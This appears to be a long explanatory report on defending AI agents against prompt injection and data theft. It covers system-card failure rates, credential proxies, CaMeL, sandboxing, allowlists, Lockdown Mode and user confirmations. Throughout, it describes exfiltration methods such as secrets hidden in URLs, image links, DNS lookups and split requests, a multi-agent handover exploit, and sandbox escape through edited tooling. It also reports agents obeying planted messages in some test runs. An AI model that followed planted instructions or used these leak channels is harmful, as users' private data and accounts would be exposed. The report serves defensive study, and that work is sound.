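Newer models do much better against planted instructions. The results below come from the developers' system cards, some as reported by TechRepublic and The Decoder. "Indirect" attacks are those planted in content the agent reads, as opposed to attempts by the user to override the developer's instructions.

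| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% |

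Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's own test and by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's outside test. Both are gains, but the outside test is the better guide because OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach both to train Astra and to test it, so Astra may have become especially good at resisting that attacker. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests, covering coding, tool use and computer use. It ran them on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so its figure reflects the safeguards as well as the model.

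Another of OpenAI's tests shows that a model can do well against one type of planted text and badly against another. The company gave agents a browsing task with a simulated message board, where planted messages urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, followed the messages in 52% of runs. Astra did not follow them in any run. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not a normal failure rate.

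The results for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. They look better than Astra's on Gray Swan's test, but comparing them directly is risky because the two companies may have used different sets of attacks or different safeguards.

In its *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also warned that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some kinds of malicious instructions. Without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting planted instructions and refusing harmful users are evidently separate skills, so a model can improve at one without improving at the other.

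Cheaper models have also become better at ignoring planted instructions. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reported this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

Developers still differ in which injection results they publish. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had reported results for Opus 4.8 in four settings, with multiple attempts in some. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connectors, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because recent models score too close to the maximum for it to be informative. Its Gray Swan results for Astra are much more useful because they include repeated attempts.

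### Whether training can ever be enough

In December 2025, in a post about strengthening its Atlas browser against prompt injection, OpenAI acknowledged that the problem might never be fully solved. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 later suggested that Anthropic might have solved it for browsers.

The falling failure rates are one reason to train agents against planted instructions, and the limits of other safeguards are another. A network rule can stop an agent from sending a file to a stranger, but it can't detect a false claim about a company's finances planted on a web page to mislead the agent. Only a system that understands the text has a chance of noticing. Training also leaves the agent free to do its job. SC Media describes pilot projects that failed because companies restricted their agents so much that they were no longer useful.

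Critics reply that a low failure rate is not a guarantee. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and that assumes future attacks will resemble the tested ones, while attackers will try to make theirs different. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control." They want a separate program to check each action against fixed rules, because persuasive text has no effect on such a program.

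NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* supports this view. The company's red team attacked a range of agents over six months and found that it could routinely get around both warnings in prompts and models acting as judges. It used social engineering, gradual manipulation, or attacks hidden in normal work such as installing a software package. The team recommends strict limits on access, code execution and network connections, enforced outside the model.

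But fixed limits protect only the companies that use them. The agents NVIDIA exploited often lacked basic access controls, had unrestricted network access or held passwords in plain text. SC Media found that no mainstream agent software had adopted the more ambitious designs that separate data from instructions. For many users, the model's training is therefore the main protection.

The amount of protection depends on the attacker. SC Media notes that the best-known cases of prompt injection are still research demonstrations. It also cites an April 2026 Google study that searched an archive of public web pages for planted instructions. Google found pranks, attempts to manipulate search rankings and attempts to steal data, and a 32% rise in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

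A well-trained model will probably resist most text that an attacker has copied from elsewhere and left on a page for any agent that visits. Training protects less well against the persistent attacker Willison had in mind. The developer of an agent that holds valuable data therefore has to assume that the model will eventually follow a planted instruction, and limit what the agent can read and send when that happens.

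## Limiting the private data an agent can see and share

An agent cannot leak data it never sees, however persuasive a planted instruction is. Withholding data is therefore more dependable than training or monitoring, which only make a successful attack less likely. Withholding data also protects against the agent's own mistakes. But an agent needs some private data to be useful. The client briefing described earlier requires the user's calendar, but not their email password or last month's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch measures for ChatGPT agent mostly tried to keep out data that the task didn't need.

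### Passwords and saved logins

When ChatGPT agent reached a login page, it paused and asked the user to take over its browser. In this "takeover mode", the user typed the password into the remote browser, and OpenAI captured no screenshots until the user handed control back, so the agent never saw the password. OpenAI also said it did not collect or store anything users typed in this mode.

An attacker could not get the password by planting an instruction to reveal it, unless the user had also typed it into the chat. But once the user returned control, the agent was logged in and could read anything in the account. In the restaurant example, takeover mode would hide the user's Gmail password, but the agent could still read the reset code that the attacker wants.

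The agent also stayed logged in to websites after a task ended, because its browser kept cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to keep people logged in. OpenAI therefore added a setting that deleted all browsing data and logged the agent out of every website with one click. This protected the accounts from later attacks if the user remembered to use it, but it could not recover data that had already leaked. Screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, so an image of a bank statement could remain after the agent had logged out of the bank.

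ChatGPT Work, the agent's successor, has a sign-in form for passwords. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the form passes the username and password directly to the remote browser without showing them to the model. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. Hiding a password from the agent is little help if the agent has led the user to a fake page that collects passwords. Users can also now clear the data for one site at a time.

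The new browser still stays logged in for later tasks until the session expires. As Notebookcheck pointed out, anyone with a saved cookie can get into an account without the password or the second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. An attacker who plants an instruction doesn't need to steal the cookie, because the agent's browser sends it to the site automatically.

### Connectors and memory

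The read-only connectors prevented some damage at launch, such as a planted instruction deleting a user's files through the Google Drive connector. They gave much less protection against data theft, because the agent could use another tool to send out what it had read. The protection also ended whenever the user logged the agent in to a service to make changes there.

Disabling a connector is a stronger measure, because the agent then can't read data through it. But the setting is all or nothing, so a user who connects Gmail to let the agent find one dinner invitation exposes password reset codes and old correspondence as well. Users must also remember to change the setting for each task. Businesses had firmer control, because the owner of a company's ChatGPT workspace could decide which apps the agent could use.

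OpenAI also advised users to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." A narrow request makes it easier for the model, and for any monitor that compares the model's actions with the request, to recognise an instruction that isn't part of the task.

ChatGPT's memory carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI switched memory off for the agent at launch so that attackers could not use planted instructions to steal what it held. A malicious restaurant page might still expose the user's connected email, but not a health problem the user had mentioned to ChatGPT months before. Switching memory off probably also stopped attackers from planting instructions there that would affect later tasks, although OpenAI gave only theft as its reason.

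### What replaced the launch limits

OpenAI had said it might revisit the memory ban, and its newer agents can use memory. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe "dots", always-on agents introduced in September 2026 that have memory and access to connected apps. Its *Workspace agents security overview* lists memory, if the company has enabled it, among the data OpenAI's business agents can reach.

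If a user has memory on, ChatGPT may also use some of the information it reads in Gmail, Calendar or Drive for personalisation, according to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*. Users can limit memory to a single project, which keeps out conversations from elsewhere. But OpenAI does not offer its agent, ChatGPT Work, in projects with that setting.

Connectors, which OpenAI now calls apps, are no longer read-only. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists creating and updating information among the things they can do, and OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced that ability for several file and project services. In place of the fixed limit, users choose when ChatGPT must ask. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes three settings:

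- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT take actions it classifies as low-risk without asking, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused.

The last of these is the default. OpenAI extended it to new health data connections in September 2026, explaining that more than 70% of users of the health feature already let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. That figure shows what people find convenient, but not whether the setting is safe. Business workspaces have had a similar default since June 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026), ChatGPT can read from apps automatically but asks before actions that have a meaningful outside effect, could expose sensitive information or are hard to undo.

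Administrators can also misjudge what a restriction covers. OpenAI warns that limiting an app's direct actions does not necessarily limit what ChatGPT retrieves from data it has already synced from that app.

These permissions make the agent more useful, but they protect less against theft than the launch limits did. The agent may have read the private data before it asks for anything, and the user's protection then depends on the system detecting that the next step is risky. A stranger can sometimes start the process by sending an email, because since August 2026 paying users have been able to set up tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives.

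### Accidental disclosure

Limits on data also reduce accidental leaks. For example, an agent booking a medical appointment might find a health condition in the user's calendar and enter it in an optional box on the clinic's form.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent by hand on eight tasks with a high risk of mistakenly sharing private data without the user's confirmation. The agent avoided this mistake in all eight. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that leaked data in a quarter of such tasks would still pass all eight about 10% of the time.

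OpenAI had done a similar check on Operator two months earlier. In an addendum to the system card for its o3 model, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had reviewed nine scenarios by hand and found low residual risk. It credited user confirmations with removing most of the risk of accidental leaks, so the protection depends partly on whether users read what the agent has typed into a form before they approve it.

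OpenAI used the eight tasks to test for mistakes rather than attacks, so they give little information about theft. The same agent failed a third of the tests in which planted instructions told it to fetch private data and send it out.

OpenAI also reported that the agent refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks. These were harmful requests from the user, such as digging up a stranger's private details. Limiting how much of the user's own data the agent can see or share can't prevent such requests. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests in the test, and a user whose request is refused can reword it. In ten further manual tests, the agent always refused to use highly sensitive personal data to make important decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit.

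### Keys for coding agents

A coding agent often needs a key, a secret string that lets a program use a service such as a private code repository. Storing the key in a file inside the sandbox is simplest, but then any command the agent runs may be able to read it, and a planted instruction can make the agent send it to an attacker.

A developer can prevent an agent from giving away an access key by using a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles the agent's requests to other services. When the agent needs to download private code, it sends a request without the real key. The proxy checks that the request is going to the approved service, adds the key and forwards it. It then passes the code back to the agent, which never has the key.

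Like takeover mode, a proxy hides the secret without removing the access that comes with it. If the key allows its holder to delete code, a planted instruction can still make the agent delete code through the proxy. The developer needs to issue a key with narrow permissions, or have the proxy check what each request would do as well as where it is going. The proxy also can't protect copies of the key left elsewhere on the computer, which is a concern with Codex because its sandbox gives commands broad read access to files.

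The record of a session can also expose secrets. When a user shares a Codex chat, OpenAI leaves out the commands and their output and removes text that matches known patterns for secrets. The company still advises users to check the shared copy, because other sensitive material may remain.

### Tracking where data came from

All these measures control what an agent can see, but once private notes and a stranger's message are in the same context, the measures don't control which notes the agent sends or where it sends them. A data-flow system adds that control by labelling each piece of data with its origin and checking the label before the data leaves.

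The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.

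Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in the team's chat channel and send him some client notes. This example is adapted from a plan in *CaMeLoT*.

1. The privileged model writes the plan, which is to read the channel, extract Bob's address, open the notes and email them to that address. It has not seen any of the messages in the channel.
2. The interpreter reads the channel and labels the messages as untrusted. An attacker has posted two of them. One contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, and the other falsely claims that Bob has a new address.
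3. The quarantined model reads the messages and has to return an email address. It can't forward the inbox, because it has no mail tool and the plan contains no such step. But it believes the false claim and returns the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter opens the notes and labels them as readable only by the user and the client team, which includes Bob.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy that private data may go only to people allowed to read it. The attacker's address is not on the list, so the interpreter blocks the email.

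Dividing the agent in two kept it from following the instruction to forward the inbox, but only the labels stopped the notes from going to the wrong address. The labels depend on a sensible policy. If the list of readers did not include Bob, the interpreter would also block a legitimate email to him, or would have to ask the user.

CaMeL also cannot verify that the information it handles is true. If the plan is to send a contract once the client has agreed, an attacker can trigger that step by forging a message of agreement. The attacker can choose only among branches already in the plan.

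### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, chat, banking and travel settings. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks.

In a later paper, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger drawback in a more complicated setting, where one agent delegates parts of a task to others. They adapted AgentDojo to this setting and ran 949 attack cases for each model and design. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

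| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted, but included it in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well as sending them to Julie.

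Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, prevents this by splitting each message between agents into trusted instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and data, which it can't. The interpreter blocks any attempt to put tool output into the instructions.

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. One likely reason for the losses is that the privileged model has to write its whole plan without seeing what the tools return. The researchers had to describe each tool's output format in advance so that the model could write a program to process that output.

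Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies on who may receive data. The low attack rates therefore come from separating instructions from data, and the tests do not measure how well the reader labels work. The tests also leave out the legitimate emails that a strict policy would block, so a company that used such policies might see more tasks fail.

*CaMeLoT* tries to reduce the waste from blocked actions by checking the plan before the agent runs any of it. A developer could write a rule that the agent must never message an untrusted recipient. In the example with Bob, the address comes from the quarantined model, whose output has the least trusted label, so the checker would reject the plan before the agent read any messages. The checker would then show the privileged model which path broke the rule so that the model could write a better plan. The check is conservative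 and would reject this plan even if no attacker had posted anything.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would have reduced the number of tasks it completed without preventing any thefts. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt might still succeed against the model, and they cite large-scale tests in which every leading model failed at least some of the time. CaMeL has the advantage of separating instructions from data without relying on the model to recognise an attack. That advantage probably justifies completing fewer tasks for an agent with access to a company's mailboxes, but not for one that only reads public web pages.

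## Limiting what an agent can reach on the network

An attacker who has tricked an agent into collecting private data still has to receive it, so network limits can prevent a theft that the model's training and the monitors didn't stop. They also reduce the damage from the agent's own mistakes. A user can delete client notes that a script copied into the wrong folder, but if the script uploads them to a public site, strangers may download them before anyone notices.

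### What a network request carries

To load a web page, a program first uses the site's name to look up the server's numerical address. It then sends the server a request containing the page's address and a method, which specifies the type of operation. GET retrieves content, and POST sends content, such as a completed form.

Even a GET request can disclose data, because the address can contain it. OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search service with the user's city, London, filled in. Opening the link helps the user find a car, but it also reveals to the service where the user lives.

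An attacker can use a web address to steal private data from an agent. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a planted instruction that directs the agent to an address on the attacker's site, ending in "data=" followed by something private. Websites routinely log the addresses visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log. Many servers accept addresses several thousand characters long, which is enough for a password reset code or a short client list.

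Even an assistant that seems only to write text on the screen can send data out, and the user may not have to click anything. When a chatbot's answer includes an image, the app fetches it from whatever address the model wrote. Programs such as Slack also open links automatically to show a preview. *Trust No AI* (2024) lists products in which its author found leaks through image addresses, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat.

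### The GET restriction in ChatGPT agent

At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal in ChatGPT agent to GET requests, and only for downloading images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government statistics, and associated information. The terminal needed limits on where it could send requests as well as on which request methods it could use.

Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent add a reset code to the web address it requests for a government dataset. The code would end up in the statistics office's logs, which the attacker can't read. If OpenAI had restricted only the request method, the agent could have sent the code to the attacker's own server in a GET request. The agent could also have posted the code on any approved site that accepts public comments or uploads if OpenAI had restricted only the destination.

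The exception for images is harder to judge because anyone can host an image. OpenAI mentioned monitors and filters on the terminal's requests but did not specify which sites could supply the images. If any site could supply them, a request for an image might still have carried data to an attacker.

The restriction also applied only to the terminal. The agent's browser could visit most websites and fill in forms, so an attacker could try to use the browser instead. Restricting the terminal more tightly still made sense because a script can send thousands of requests in a short time, and a user watching the browser would see none of them.

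### Four designs compared

A developer can cut off an agent's network access entirely or restrict it, for example with an allowlist, which blocks every destination except those listed. The table compares four designs, assuming the agent has already followed a planted instruction.

| Design | What still works | What breaks | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Work on files already on the machine | Downloads, web research and online services | Data sent through tools the block doesn't cover, or later by a program the agent altered |
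| Allowlist enforced by a proxy | Approved services | Everything else, including most web research | Data sent to an approved site where the attacker can read it |
| Cached pages in place of live ones | Research on public pages already collected | Very recent news, forms and pages behind a login | Nothing to website owners through browsing, but other tools may leak |
| Open access with monitoring | Nearly everything | Tasks stopped by false alarms | Whatever the monitor misses or notices too late |

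Developers often combine these. Codex blocks the network for commands but allows cached web search, and users can add an allowlist.

### The Codex sandbox

Codex can run commands on the user's own computer, close to files that have nothing to do with the task. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the limits that apply by default:

- Commands have no network access.
- They can write inside the workspace, the folder that holds the project, but not in the rest of the user's files.
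- They can read most files that the user can read.

A few folders inside the workspace are read-only. One holds Codex's settings, and another holds scripts that Git, a program for tracking changes to code, runs automatically. If the agent could edit these, it could loosen its own limits or leave a command for Git to run later outside the sandbox.

OpenAI lets commands read files well beyond the workspace because compilers and other programming tools depend on libraries and settings stored all over the computer. If commands could read only the workspace, many ordinary tasks would fail. OpenAI acknowledges that this may leave sensitive files readable, including settings files that contain API keys.

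Letting an agent read files broadly is much safer while the network is off. A planted instruction may make the agent run a command that reads a key, but the command can't upload it. If the user then turns on unrestricted network access to install a library, the same command can send the key to anyone. A user who changes the network setting should therefore reconsider the file setting.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a way to do this that was still in beta in mid-2026. Users can block files by name, such as those ending in ".env", where programmers often keep keys. They can also block all reads outside the workspace except for the few files that common tools need. The second option is safer for anyone who isn't sure where all their keys are.

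Turning the network off also prevents Codex from downloading the libraries a project needs, unless the user approves the command. The cloud version partly avoids this problem by working in two phases, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The setup phase has network access and any keys the user has provided, so it can install the libraries. OpenAI then removes the keys, and the agent works offline by default. A malicious library could still do harm if it runs during setup, when it could use both the keys and the network.

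The network block covers only commands run on the user's machine. Connectors and browser tools have their own controls. An agent whose commands are all offline could still leak a file through a connector that can send email. The model also runs on OpenAI's servers, so any text it reads from a file must be sent there.

The agent can also cause harm later by changing a program the user will run. OpenAI's example is Prettier, which tidies the layout of code. The agent could add malicious code to the project's copy of Prettier, which the agent is allowed to edit. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever the user saves a file, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox. The user might not notice the change, because Git often ignores the folder that holds such programs. OpenAI relies on the model's training to make this misuse less likely.

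### Making the block hold

A network block has to apply to every program the agent starts, including programs designed to get around it. OpenAI's first attempt on Windows did not do this. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the prototype changed settings that programs normally check before going online, so that their traffic went to a dead end. This stopped many ordinary tools, but Wiesen called the protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and open a connection itself.

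The team wanted to use the Windows firewall instead, but couldn't write a rule that applied only to the agent's commands while those commands ran under the user's own account. The redesigned sandbox therefore runs them under a separate Windows account. The firewall blocks all outbound traffic from that account, so a program can't avoid the block by ignoring a setting. However, an administrator has to approve the setup, which the first design didn't require.

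The sandbox also has to be running. GitLab, which makes software for programming teams, uses Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime for some of its agents. If the machine can't start the sandbox, the agent by default runs without it and logs a warning. Administrators can now set the job to fail instead. Codex on a Mac refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits. Refusal is the better default for an agent with access to private code, because few people will read the log of a job that appears to have worked.

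A sandbox can also have bugs. OpenAI has fixed two in Codex that let code get past the sandbox's limits, according to IlSoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host*.

### The name-lookup leak

ChatGPT also runs code in a sandbox when a user asks it to analyse a file. OpenAI had blocked the sandbox from connecting directly to the internet, but in early 2026 the security company Check Point found a way around the block. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported that a single malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files. A custom version of ChatGPT built by an attacker could have done the same.

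The leak used the name lookup that normally comes before a web request. According to Check Point, lookups still worked because the system treated them as part of its normal operation. A lookup may pass from server to server until it reaches the one responsible for the name, and an attacker can own that server. Data hidden in the name can therefore reach the attacker even if the program never opens a web page.

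ChatGPT was supposed to ask for approval before sending a user's data to an outside service. It didn't ask here, because its safeguards did not treat a lookup as sending data.

Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reported that OpenAI told Check Point it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, which is moderately reassuring, although a leak designed to go unnoticed may leave little evidence.

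The case weakens any safety argument that depends on an agent having "no network". A developer has to show that every kind of outgoing message is blocked, including those that ordinary software sends in the background. Testers can check this by trying to get data out of the sandbox, but they may miss a channel nobody has thought of.

### Allowlists and proxies

Many agents need at least a few online services. A proxy like the credential proxy described earlier, which adds a key to approved requests, can also enforce an allowlist of destinations. The agent's commands send their traffic to the proxy, which forwards only requests to destinations on the list.

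To limit which sites commands can reach in Codex, the user has to turn on both network access and the proxy. If only network access is on, commands can contact any server. With the proxy on as well, they can't reach an outside site until the user adds it to the allowlist. A rule that blocks a site always overrides one that allows it. An allowlist entry of just an asterisk allows every public site that isn't specifically blocked, which removes most of the protection.

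Codex also blocks addresses on private networks by default, so that a command can't reach a company's internal systems through the computer. An attacker may try to get around this by pointing an approved domain name to a private address after the proxy has checked it. OpenAI warns that its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises users who expect such attacks to add controls at a lower level of the network.

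The proxy also has a "limited" mode, in which commands can use only GET and two other HTTP methods for reading information, according to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026). This mode turns off a more general way of relaying traffic, because the proxy can't inspect those encrypted connections to check that a command is only reading. With a short allowlist, limited mode works much like the restriction on ChatGPT agent's terminal.

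The main weakness of an allowlist is that it approves a site and everyone who uses it. One of OpenAI's sample configurations allows GitHub addresses, and anyone can open a GitHub account. If the agent can write to GitHub, a planted instruction might make it publish private code in the attacker's project, and a proxy that checked only the domain would approve the request. OpenAI notes that its rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

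An approved service may be able to contact sites that are not on the allowlist. GitLab warns that an agent that takes over such a service gains all of its connections. An allowlist with ten entries can therefore give access to far more than ten sites.

Allowlists suit coding agents best, because a project usually depends on a small number of known services. They work much less well for research. The client briefing described earlier, for example, might need pages from dozens of news sites that the user could not name in advance.

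### Checking links one at a time

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites for the links ChatGPT opens, but decided it would not be enough. Many legitimate sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere. If the check covers only the first address, an attacker can use a trusted site to send the agent to a hostile one. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people might learn to click through them without reading.

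OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is in an index of public web addresses, collected by a program with no access to users' conversations or accounts. An address already in the index is unlikely to contain a secret from the current conversation, so the agent can open it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

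This check would probably have caught the attack on Notion's agent described earlier, because no index of public pages would have contained a web address built from client names and revenue figures.

However, the index also lacks many harmless addresses, such as those for a search with the user's city filled in or a page published a few minutes ago. Some websites also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so it requests confirmation for every link to them.

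OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data in the address itself. A page that passes can still be unsafe to read, because an attacker's page can be in the index and contain planted instructions. An attacker may also learn a little from which indexed pages the agent opens, just as a series of ordinary searches can reveal a client list.

OpenAI has extended this approach, which it calls Safe Url, to its Atlas browser and deep research. When OpenAI detects that information from the conversation would go to a third party, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

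### Cached pages and Lockdown Mode

A stricter option is to stop the agent from contacting websites and let it read stored copies instead. In ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, the browser reads only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker's server receives nothing, even if the model is tricked into trying to contact it. OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

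To provide this protection, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits or turns off many features, including images in answers, file downloads, live connectors, deep research and Agent Mode. It could not have been used to protect ChatGPT agent, because turning it on would have disabled the agent. Lockdown Mode is better suited to someone who wants to discuss confidential documents with a chatbot than to someone who wants a task done online.

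An organisation's administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available in Lockdown Mode. Each app or action they allow may reopen a way to send data out, so the strength of the protection depends partly on their choices.

Codex's web search returns cached results from an index that OpenAI maintains, unless the user asks for live results or gives the agent full access to the computer. The cache reduces the agent's exposure to newly planted text, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. A cached page can still contain false information or a planted instruction.

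Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed rules, which an attacker can't get around by persuasion, rather than on another AI model's judgement. But he inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. Both views are reasonable, since few users will face a determined thief, but the name-lookup leak supports Willison's concern. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February, a week before it fully fixed that leak.

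### Open access with monitoring

An agent that does open-ended research may need the live web. The developer can then leave the network open and watch for leaks, but must monitor the agent's network traffic as well as its answers.

*Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that automatically load a preview of any link they are given. Planted instructions caused the agent to send an unintended network request about 89% of the time, while its reply to the user looked normal. Safety checks that examined only the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks. The network requests were a much clearer sign of an attack and produced no false alarms in control runs without one.

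An attacker can make a secret harder to spot in the traffic by splitting it across several requests, because a monitor that checks each request separately may miss it. Splitting also reduced the attack's measured success on a single try by 73%. An attacker who can keep trying may still prefer splitting because it lowers the chance of being noticed.

A busy product would probably produce some false alarms, although these experiments produced none. The experiments ran in a local test setup, where unexpected requests were easy to recognise. An agent researching ten clients would send many requests that no one had predicted, and some would legitimately contain the clients' names.

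A monitor that blocks suspicious requests has to check each one before it leaves, and it will sometimes stop legitimate work. A monitor that records traffic without blocking it doesn't interrupt the agent, but it detects a theft only after the data has gone. That may be soon enough for a stolen API key, which the user can cancel, but not for a client list or a medical record.

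## Asking the user before the agent acts

Some harmful actions can get past every safeguard described so far. If an agent emails client notes to the wrong colleague, the address may be on the company's approved list, and a monitor may not flag the message. The user would probably spot the mistake if the agent showed them the email before sending it.

OpenAI built three levels of human involvement into ChatGPT agent. The agent asked before taking some actions, worked on some sites only while the user watched, and refused some tasks. The approach came from Operator. For that agent, OpenAI had sorted users' goals and the steps towards them by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying shoes, for example, involves searching, going to the checkout and paying. Searching does no harm, but buying the wrong pair wastes the user's money or time, so the agent has to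 ask before it pays. OpenAI judged stock trading too risky even with the user's approval.

### Confirmation, Watch Mode and refusal

The agent asks for confirmation just before a step that changes something in the outside world, such as sending an email or deleting a calendar event. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Operator to delete every email under a Gmail label. Operator selected the emails, said it was about to delete them and asked whether to proceed. OpenAI trained the model to ask, so this safeguard works only if the model recognises that it should.

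Watch Mode relied less on the model's judgement. It switched on when ChatGPT agent used its visual browser in a sensitive place, such as an email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. If the user became inactive or left the conversation, the agent paused. This meant that someone was probably at the screen while the agent worked, but they may not have been paying attention. Watch Mode also removed much of the convenience of an agent, because the user couldn't do something else while it sorted their mail. OpenAI published no figures on how often people in Watch Mode caught a mistake.

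OpenAI also listed Watch Mode as a safeguard against harmful requests. Like confirmations, it is weak against them because the person watching is the one who made the request.

The strictest level was refusal, which applied to tasks such as bank transfers. Refusal can protect a user who would have approved a mistaken transfer without checking the account number.

### How often the agent asked

OpenAI measured confirmation recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which the agent asked for it. The table shows recall and refusal rates from the ChatGPT agent system card.

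| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator on o3 | Operator on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before relevant actions in general | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Asked before financial transactions | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Asked before high-stakes messages | 99.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Asked before changing permissions, such as who can open a document | 100% | not reported | not reported |
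| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% | 92% |
| Refused disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling | 97% | not reported | not reported |

OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test, but it did not publish a corrected figure. If half the failures were test errors, the true rate would be about 95.5%. Most of the real failures probably involved less serious actions, since the scores for critical actions were nearly perfect.

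The 89% refusal rate for high-stakes financial tasks is more worrying. The agent went along with about one in nine of them, compared with one in 50 for Operator on o3, and OpenAI did not explain why the refusal rate fell. The agent would probably still ask for confirmation before making a transfer it should have refused, since it scored 100% on confirming financial transactions. But confirmation does little to protect a user whom a fraudster has persuaded to request the transfer, because the user will approve it.

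Later models scored about as well on confirmations. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 asked the user before 100% of financial transactions, 98% of high-stakes messages and 94% of relevant actions overall. OpenAI now puts the confirmation rules in the system message, where it can change them quickly. Developers who build on the model can also customise the rules, so these scores may not apply to another company's product.

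### What recall leaves out

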